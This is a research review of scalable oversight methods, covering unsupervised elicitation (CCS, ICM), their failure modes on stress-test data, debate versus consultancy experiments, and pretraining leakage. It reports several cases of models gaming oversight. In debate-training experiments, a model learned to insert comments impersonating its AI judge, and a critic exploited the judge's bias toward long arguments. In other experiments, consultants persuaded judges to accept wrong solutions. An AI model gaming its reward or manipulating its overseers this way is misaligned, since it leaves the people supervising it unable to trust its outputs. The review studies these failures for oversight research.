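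When they compared probes with fine-tuning on correct labels, Burns and colleagues also tried a probe on a model that had first trained on weak labels:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original model, with correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

All three of these need correct labels, so none can be used without ground truth. But the middle result shows that fine-tuning on weak labels made it easier for a simple probe to read the correct answers from the model's activations, closing 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers the model itself gave after training on weak labels. Burns and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on weak labels first, then looking for the right probe with a method that doesn't need correct labels.

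### Looking for consistent answers

One such method already existed. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works as follows:

1. Write each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
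2. Record the model's activations for each version. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from the first and the average of all the "No" activations from the second. This removes most of the difference due to the words themselves.
3. Train a linear probe to turn the two sets of activations into probabilities, p and q, that each version is true. No labels are needed, because the probe only has to minimise [p − (1 − q)]² + min(p, q)².

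The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, but if both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

CCS was 71.2% accurate across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

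CCS can fail because truth isn't the only feature that differs between the two versions. Suppose every question mentions a professor's opinion. Exactly one of "Yes" and "No" will agree with the professor, so a probe that detects agreement can have a very low loss whether or not the professor is right. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes truth is the most salient feature left once the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" is removed.

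Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this with internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM looks for a whole set of labels that make sense together, according to the model, and then trains the model on them. It gives each set of labels a score:

U = α · P − I

P measures mutual predictability. ICM calculates it by hiding one label at a time, showing the model all the other labelled examples, and adding up the log probabilities the model gives the hidden labels. If there are four examples and the model gives each hidden label a probability of 0.9, P is 4 × log 0.9, or about −0.4. If the model recognises no pattern in the labels and gives each a probability of 0.6, P is about −2.0. The term I counts logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct.

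A set in which every label is "true" is very predictable, so predictability alone isn't enough. The consistency check rules out such a set because some of its labels contradict each other. Without the check, the search almost always ended with identical labels on Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot replies, but rarely did on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

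1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates, choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, keep it with a probability that shrinks with the size of the loss and as the search goes on.

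The search can correct early mistakes because it can revisit earlier examples. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong.

The table gives test accuracy. Every method except CCS, which is a probe, fine-tunes a Llama model on labels from a different source. The model had 8 billion parameters for GSM8K, where the task is to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, and 70 billion for the other two.

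| | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Correct labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| Human labels | – | – | 65.5% |

The ICM labels gave clearly better results than equally accurate labels with random mistakes, so the tasks' tolerance for some errors doesn't fully explain why the ICM labels were useful. Wen, Ankner and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels work better because they fit the model's own understanding of the task.

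They also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons between chatbot replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The reward model was on average less accurate than one trained on 5,000 human labels, but 6% better than one trained on 512.

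*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats ICM, debate and bootstrapping as related ways of choosing the behaviour that is most likely, as a whole, under a pretrained model. According to the theory, this succeeds if the model's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before training on the task, is close to the process that generated the data. So if the model's most natural interpretation of the data is a popular misconception, the most coherent set of labels will reflect that misconception. If the desired concept is arbitrary, like a preference for poems about the sun, ICM cannot find it.

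### How much do the standard datasets prove?

ICM's results look less impressive next to simpler methods. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested its components separately. They had the model label the training examples without any help, removed contradictions by trusting its most confident answers, and fine-tuned it on the resulting labels. On GSM8K and Alpaca, this nearly matched fine-tuning on correct labels. On Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labelled example scored within a point of prompts with correct labels.

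Another simple method, bootstrapped prompting, puts the model's own answers into the next prompt as examples and repeats the process. It uses one model throughout, unlike the bootstrapping in the chess experiments. Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that closing most of the gap on datasets like these isn't a demanding standard.

The comparison also depends on how many examples have correct labels. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times more labelled examples than Wen, Ankner and colleagues used. With the full training sets, training on correct labels gained about 10 percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this scale, so we don't know whether it has the same problem.

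In an attempt to reproduce ICM on Alpaca with the published code and settings, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. Only someone with the correct labels could have known to stop at the peak. Running time was another obstacle. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end chips, while bootstrapped prompting labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

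The consistency rule for TruthfulQA also revealed part of the answer key. It required two responses to the same question to get the same label if and only if their correct labels matched. Suppose three responses name three different cities and all are wrong. The rule then allows only all true or all false, and all true is easy to reject because the responses contradict each other. Some of ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA may therefore come from the ground truth that the testbed was supposed to hold out.

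### Harder data

Standard datasets have three other convenient features. Truth is usually the most salient difference between examples, about half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that lack each of these in turn. They compared the following methods on Llama 3.1 models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning:

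- Prompting, either with no examples or with bootstrapped ones. They chose bootstrapping over ICM because it had produced labels of similar accuracy at much lower cost.
- CCS.
- Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences between the "true" and "false" versions of the prompts vary most.
- An easy-to-hard probe, trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.
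- A probe that combines the last idea with CCS, by minimising the CCS loss on the hard questions and the ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones.
- Ensembles of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. Their weights depended either on agreement within the ensemble or on performance on the easy questions.

Prompts and probes with correct labels served as ceilings.

The researchers took pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong, and inserted a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers. They chose the professor's answer at random, so this salient feature carried no information about which solution was right. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead changed the punctuation of one solution, and within 2 when they changed its tense. The researchers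 suspect that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most because it was the most salient to the model.

Features that occur naturally in the data were a bigger problem. LIAR is a collection of political statements labelled for factual accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, most methods still sorted the statements by politics. Only ensembles of principal components avoided this. In a similar test on comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Only bootstrapped prompting avoided this, so no method passed both tests.

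Unbalanced training data had less predictable effects. CCS and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct GSM8K solutions than on balanced data, as expected, but they did as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions. This is surprising because the normalization step in CCS should remove information about truth in both cases. If every solution is wrong, every version ending in "true" is a false statement and every version ending in "false" is a true one, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference in truth along with the difference in wording.

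A more realistic test came from Ctrl-Z, an earlier experiment in which AI agents carried out computing tasks and some also tried to download and run malware. Each example is a sequence of ten commands, and the method has to rank safe sequences above malicious ones. The score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence ranks above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. Most commands in real use are harmless, so the researchers trained the methods on data that was 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

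On the two unbalanced versions, the easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, and no other method exceeded 0.75. The probe had an advantage because it trained only on statements about numbers, so the balance of the commands couldn't affect it. But with the 8-billion-parameter model it scored only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 on balanced data. The best method depended on both model size and the balance of the examples.

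In their summary of the work, Canavan and colleagues explain that unsupervised methods did poorly even on the balanced commands, partly because they picked up features such as length. Length didn't help because safe and malicious sequences were about equally long. A method could do better than chance just by detecting a weaker model's style, since that model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but none of the steps in the malicious ones.

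For questions without a correct answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and opinions something in between. They measured this as relative confidence:

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²]

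G stands for the scores of the mathematics solutions and P for those of the political opinions. If the two sets have the same mean, and the variance is 4 for mathematics and 1 for politics, relative confidence is 2/2.5, or 80%. If the two sets have the same distribution, it is 50%. It falls further if the method gives all the mathematics low scores and all the politics high ones. With variances of 4 and 1 again, but means 4 apart, it is 2/6.5, or about 31%.

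Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. Some had learned to separate mathematics from politics, partly because the dataset mixes two such different kinds of text. Bootstrapped prompting failed in a more worrying way. It worked well on mathematics but classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, a failure that its accuracy on mathematics alone would not have revealed.

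The comparison gave the unsupervised probes two kinds of help that a real user wouldn't have. The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers chose whichever gave the better score. They also read activations from the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K questions, which may have put the other probes at a disadvantage. CCS still did badly on the harder data. The researchers also tried the revised normalization from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, which should help with distracting features, but it made no appreciable difference on questions that mentioned a professor.

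### What about fine-tuning?

Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so their results can't show whether the confidence loss would do better than CCS on this data. It may have some of the same problems, because it strengthens whatever the strong model already predicts and, in its usual form, assumes balanced labels. But it also uses a supervisor's labels, which carry information about the intended task. If a weak supervisor judged political statements by their accuracy, however poorly, its labels might steer the strong model away from sorting the statements by politics. The labels would help much less if the supervisor had the same political bias.

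Existing tests of fine-tuning on tasks closer to alignment are inconclusive. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) used GPT-2 small to supervise GPT-2 medium on two tasks, and used GPT-1 and GPT-2 for the third. The safety task was to recognise unsafe prompts. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, so PGR was 0.18. Combining the votes of several weak supervisors raised the student's score to 0.754, but PGR fell slightly to 0.17 because the supervisors' score rose more, to 0.731.

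The toxicity task measured how toxic the models' continuations of a text were. The average score (lower is better) was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. Ye and colleagues report a PGR of 0.373, but that is the share of the gap that remained. By their own formula, the PGR should be 0.037/0.059, or about 0.63. In the legal task, which was to decide whether a privacy policy excerpt is relevant to a question, the student again did better than its supervisor.

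These results show that weak-to-strong training can help with such subjects, but the evidence is limited because the models are tiny by current standards and the supervisors were nearly as capable as the students. The safety task may also have been easier than it sounds. ChatGPT wrote some of the safe prompts, while the unsafe ones came from existing collections, so a model could partly separate them by style. Canavan and colleagues added this kind of distracting feature on purpose, but here it would raise the score.

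Moral judgment is even closer to what alignment researchers care about, but competing moral frameworks make it hard to agree on correct labels. Partly for that reason, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to three benchmarks of moral reasoning in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. The disagreement also makes the results hard to interpret, because a method that reproduces a benchmark's labels may have elicited sound moral judgment or only the opinions most common in the model's training data.

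### Failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues could identify these failures only because they had the correct labels, which real users of unsupervised elicitation would lack. The method could be used, for example, to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would overlook. If it sorted their actions by length or political flavour, it would still produce a full set of labels, and these would look confident and consistent because the method selects for those qualities. Canavan and colleagues warn that the problem might stay hidden until the method failed catastrophically.

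The obvious precaution is to check the method on cases that people can judge. This would catch a probe that responds to length, as long as length doesn't predict truth in those cases. It wouldn't catch a probe that detects what experts believe, because experts are nearly always correct on questions they can answer. Their beliefs differ from the truth only on harder questions, where no one can check. EleutherAI, whose results varied between datasets, likewise concluded that developers would need a more reliable source of truth than unaided human supervision.

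Testbeds like those of Canavan and colleagues can lower the risk by exposing methods to known traps before anyone relies on them, but they can't include traps that nobody has thought of. In the discussion below Shrivastava and colleagues' post, one reader worried that developers would adopt the smallest fix that passes the latest benchmark. A reply proposed a stricter test, under which a technique would be promising if it solved 90% of the problem across a range of realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, without exploiting differences between the benchmarks and reality. None of the methods Canavan and colleagues compared comes close to this standard, since none was reliable even on their own three challenges.

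## Does debate help a weak judge, or does that depend on the testbed?

Unsupervised elicitation can fail unnoticed partly because nobody checks the answers for mistakes. Debate gives that task to a second model. To find out whether this helps, researchers compare debate with two simpler protocols. Suppose a judge who is poor at arithmetic has to decide whether 221 is prime.

- In direct answering, the judge decides without help.
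- In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and the judge may ask it questions. The experimenter usually assigns the answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. It might point out that 221 isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11, which is true and sounds convincing.
- In debate, a second model argues for the opposite answer. It can reply that 13 × 17 = 221, and the judge then has only one multiplication to check.

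Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Debate and consultancy also have open versions, in which the strong model argues for the answer it considers correct. In open debate, the other debater must oppose that answer.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Early evidence for debate between language models came mainly from questions about short stories that the judge could not read. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate would also help with other kinds of gap between judge and debaters. They used nine tasks, each with 128 questions that had two possible answers.

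On three tasks, the debaters had an article and the judge saw only the passages they quoted from it. On five others, covering mathematics, logic, common misconceptions, general knowledge and difficult science, the debaters had no extra information, so their only possible advantage over the judge was greater capability. The ninth task used images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant.

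Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task, but the comparison with direct answering was less favourable:

| Judge | Debaters have an article | Debaters have no extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

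On the image task, the difference between debate and direct answering was not significant either. On the article tasks, every judge did best when it simply read the article.

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters, which were copies of it and, on tasks without an article, had no information it lacked. The two judges of intermediate strength are the most relevant to oversight, and debate helped them slightly or not at all.

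Beating consultancy is limited evidence that debate helps a judge. Consultants are assigned at random to argue for the right or wrong answer, so a judge who always believes them will be right half the time, even on questions the judge could have answered alone. Debate avoids this problem just by presenting both sides.

Open consultancy is a harder test because the consultant usually picks the right answer. It did so on 88% of questions in the article tasks, 84% in the tasks without extra information and 71% in the image task. On the article tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. But the consultant was about equally persuasive whether its choice was right or wrong. Judges in open debate were much better at rejecting wrong choices, though they also accepted fewer correct ones.

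How often the strong model is right can therefore affect which protocol has the higher accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's answers, right or wrong, but after a debate accepts 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the strong model is right 88% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 80% with consultancy and 76% with debate. If it is right only 71% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 67% with consultancy and 71% with debate. A testbed full of questions that the strong model can answer will favour protocols that encourage the judge to trust it, although oversight matters most when the model is wrong.

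### When the critic is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps when no information is hidden from the judge. In their version, a proposer writes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. Neither has to defend an answer it believes is false. The judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct.

They started with 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and later added competition mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, the average of its scores on correct and incorrect solutions.

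| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
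| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The researchers count five of these eight pairings as successes for debate over consultancy: both logic pairings, the strongest code pairing and the first two maths pairings. But in maths, consultancy was worse than showing the judge the solution with no argument, because the consultant persuaded judges to accept wrong solutions. The gpt-oss pairing counts as a success in maths only because consultancy lowered its judge's score. The judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 with just the solution.

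Debate helped on code and logic only when the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when reading the solution alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and counted how often it had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, so adding a critic seems to have made it less careful.

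The researchers describe this as a threshold of judge ability below which debate doesn't help. A judge's ability to solve the problems is a poor guide to where the threshold lies. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone, yet debate raised its macro-F1 by 14 points compared with consultancy. The gpt-oss judge solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing from debate. Checking whether a proposed rule fits a puzzle may be much easier than finding the rule. Because they tested so few pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

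Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful code and logic pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. Asking for a single critique could therefore save compute when labelling answers.

Judges who benefited ended up within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, which is another reason for caution. They may have been checking the critic's claims, but they also tended to share its mistakes. In the strongest code pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this drop is a selection effect, since critics make more mistakes on harder problems. Even so, the experiment may mostly measure how well the critic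 grades solutions. One reader objected that a critic with no reason to mislead the judge is part of a grading procedure, whereas oversight research needs to test opponents.

The size of the benefit also depended on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, debate's lead over consultancy in the strongest code pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because consultancy did better while debate did no worse.

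### Human judges

Whether debate helps can also depend on whether the judges are people or models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy made no significant difference. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that debate beat consultancy when people judged claims about COVID-19.

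Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Gemma 3 4B's from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant.

People and models started at different levels of accuracy, which complicates the contrast in the paper's title. The researchers balanced the human groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, which left the groups plenty of room to improve. GPT-5.2 was already right 85% of the time. When the researchers told the models to hold certain beliefs, half of them false, the models also started near 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 10 points from debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 still gained nothing. Starting accuracy therefore explains some of the difference between people and models, but probably not all of it.

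### A metric can reverse the order

On the logic puzzles in the Claude Opus pairing, about 60.8% of the proposed solutions were correct. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would therefore be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378. A judge who tossed a coin would be 50% accurate with a macro-F1 of about 0.49. Which judge scores higher therefore depends on the metric, although neither can tell a good solution from a bad one.

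This matters because consultancy makes judges more likely to accept solutions. That raises accuracy when most solutions are correct, but it can lower macro-F1 even when the judge is no worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. A fairer measure is Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions the judge accepts plus the share of incorrect ones it rejects, minus 1. A judge that accepts every solution and one that flips a coin both score 0 on average.

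After a reader raised this problem, Elasky and colleagues recalculated their results using accuracy and Youden's J. Debate still beat consultancy in the same five pairings on both metrics. But in the strongest code pairing, it led by 7.6 points in accuracy, about half its lead in macro-F1.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to evaluating protocols by the judge's accuracy. They argue that a protocol used to reward a model should give the model a reason to tell the truth, and that accurate verdicts don't guarantee this. They propose measuring the agent score difference (ASD) instead, which is the gain in log probability from arguing for a true answer rather than a false one.

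Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever answer a consultant argues for. If the consultant chooses the right answer 88% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 88%. But ASD is 0, because the consultant would persuade the judge just as well by arguing for the wrong answer. Now suppose that after a debate, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 in 80% of cases and 0.1 in the rest. Accuracy falls to 80%, but the average ASD is about 1.3. A model trained to win these debates would usually do better by arguing for the truth.

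When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side the model takes, so ASD is equivalent to a measure of the judge's score. Accuracy therefore works reasonably well for this kind of debate, but it can mislead in comparisons between debate and other protocols.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure, ASD, on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some debaters had a calculator, which the judge lacked. Debate had the highest ASD. Consultancy did worse than both a judge with no help and a protocol in which the judge reads one argument but can't ask questions. The researchers suspect that talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

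To use the measure, experimenters have to tell a model to argue for the false answer. If the model is bad at lying on request, every protocol will seem to favour the truth. A model that learned to deceive its judge during training might lie much better.

In most of these experiments, the debaters can argue however they like. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this format. Theorists have also proposed stricter formats, such as prover–estimator debate, which aims to prevent arguments that sound persuasive but are too complicated for the judge to evaluate.

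### Training with debate

The original proposal was to train models with debate, so a test-time experiment is only a substitute. An early training experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), again used short stories that the judge could not read. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with debate on hard mathematics problems and hid no information from the judge.

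In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model is rewarded when an AI judge approves of its output. The main problem with RLAIF is reward hacking, where the model learns to get the judge's approval without doing the task. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They kept the judge fixed during training and used the correct answers only to measure progress.

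The training worked as follows:

1. The model, playing a character called Alice, solves a problem.
2. A second copy, called Bob, writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
5. The model learns from both roles.

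In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. Alice soon learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy rose and then stayed roughly level.

The highest accuracies on new problems were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
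| Training with the judge alone | 72.6% |
| Training with debate | 74.7% |
| Training on correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, measured from the accuracy of judge-only training. Measured from the judge's own accuracy, as in most weak-to-strong experiments, debate recovered 76% and judge-only training 56%. Debate's peak accuracy was only about 2 points higher than that of judge-only training. The more useful result is that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak. Without the correct answers, nobody could have known to stop training there.

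The result depended on careful tuning. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The researchers then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think a debater will learn to hack the judge unless something restrains it. But the limit may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

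Kenton and colleagues also tried telling Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction, and accuracy eventually reached about its usual peak. This is a mild test, as they acknowledge, because a prompt is much easier to overcome than a goal the model has already learned.

### Does the test-time order hold?

Debate beat the judge-only baseline in this experiment, much as it beat one-sided protocols in many test-time experiments. But several narrower findings from those experiments did not hold here.

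Rebuttals, for instance, had made no difference in earlier experiments, and they made none in training with the standard judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. A critique helped this weaker judge, and letting Alice reply to the critique helped more, so that its accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with one critique.

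This seems to contradict the finding that debate doesn't help the weakest judges, but judges can be weak in different ways. A judge with 4 billion parameters may be unable to follow an argument about code. A more capable model that can't reason before answering might follow the argument but be unable to solve the problem without it. If so, a testbed's results depend on how the experimenter made the judge weak, as well as on how weak it is.

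Instead of training, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N, which takes less compute. This method generates many solutions and critiques, then selects the ones that do best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where letting the model think for longer worked better than debate.

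In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, using best-of-N to select critiques had no measurable effect beyond that of an ordinary critic. Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in preliminary training runs, where critics that didn't learn alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. Best-of-N might miss the benefit of a learning critic because it only selects from what the model would already write. Over a long training run, Alice could find new ways to exploit a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments also used only 28 questions, so they could have missed a small effect.

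The most basic difference between using debate at test time and using it in training is what counts as success. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's short account of the Google DeepMind work, explains that the researchers would keep only Alice's first answer when using the model. Bob's critiques are there to improve the training, so Bob may even lie, as long as Alice's answers improve.

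A judge can become less accurate while the model being trained improves. In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, sometimes after agreeing with it. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solutions kept getting better. This would have counted as a failure on a testbed that scored only the judge. Kenton and colleagues see it as worsening reward hacking, and note that the problems were fairly easy for the model from the start.

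### Which features change the verdict?

Debate looks best when the judge lacks information that the debaters can quote, because even a short quotation may settle the question. When everyone sees the same evidence, the benefit depends on whether the critic can find mistakes that the judge would miss and whether the judge can check them. This requires a judge that is less capable than the critic but capable enough to use the critique.

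Whether debate appears to help depends about as much on the baseline as on the judge. The most consistent result is that debate beats consultancy with assigned answers, but this is weak evidence that debate is useful. Comparing debate with a judge who reads only the answer is more informative, and some of debate's apparent successes disappear in that comparison. Accuracy is a reasonable score for labelling answers today, provided the labels are balanced. ASD is more suitable if the labels will be used as rewards.

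Training experiments are the most direct evidence, but they cover few kinds of task. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments varied the gap and the judge but didn't train any debaters. Their 2026 experiments trained debaters, but only on mathematics. Neither set of experiments shows whether debate training would work on questions of judgment, where a critic may have nothing as easy to check as 13 × 17 to point to.

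## Does human-written pretraining data make elicitation look too easy?

People can do most of the tasks in these testbeds and have written a lot about them. SciQ, one of the language datasets used by Burns and colleagues, consists of simple science questions. One might ask which gas plants absorb during photosynthesis. Burns and colleagues think GPT-4's pretraining data very probably contained similar questions, for instance from question-and-answer forums. A model trained on many such exchanges has already seen people do the task well, so weak labels may only need to show it which task to do.

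This is pretraining leakage. The engineer with a million lines of code can't rely on it, because nobody has written correct answers to questions about programs that no person understands. Any knowledge a model has about whether such a program is safe must come from another source, such as reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues call this kind of knowledge latent and expect it to be harder to elicit, which would make their results too optimistic.

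It is less clear how far leakage raises PGR. All the models in their language experiments had the same pretraining dataset, so the small supervisors were trained on the same forum posts as GPT-4. Leakage may therefore have raised the scores of the weak supervisor and of the strong model trained on ground truth, as well as the score of the strong model trained on weak labels.

### Leakage is broader than test-set contamination

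In test-set contamination, the pretraining data contains the test questions and their answers. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) distinguishes this from task contamination, where the data contains training examples for the same task. Pretraining leakage is broader still, because it includes any text in which people do something close to the task. If a biology teacher writes a new exam and never puts it online, no model can have memorised the answers, but every large language model has been trained on thousands of similar questions.

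Contamination can make a worthless method look good. Some Qwen models, for instance, scored higher on mathematics benchmarks after researchers trained them with spurious rewards, which don't depend on whether the answer is right. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces these gains mainly to benchmark problems that Qwen had memorised. On a new, clean benchmark, only correct rewards brought consistent improvement.

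Wen, Ankner and colleagues considered whether contamination could explain why internal coherence maximization (ICM), their unsupervised method, worked. They couldn't search Llama's pretraining data, but they noted that prompting without examples gave only 48% on GSM8K, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA. They had also turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false tasks. Llama, unlike Qwen, also doesn't improve with random rewards. These are fair reasons to doubt that Llama was repeating test answers from its pretraining data, but they don't rule out leakage, since people write a great deal about the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

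### Which methods should leakage help most?

Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. A prompted model continues a text, so prompting should work best when the model predicts that texts of that kind will show the task done well. Fine-tuning rewards the desired output regardless of how the model learned it. This difference may also explain why weak supervision made some of the chess models worse, since their pretraining data included chess games.

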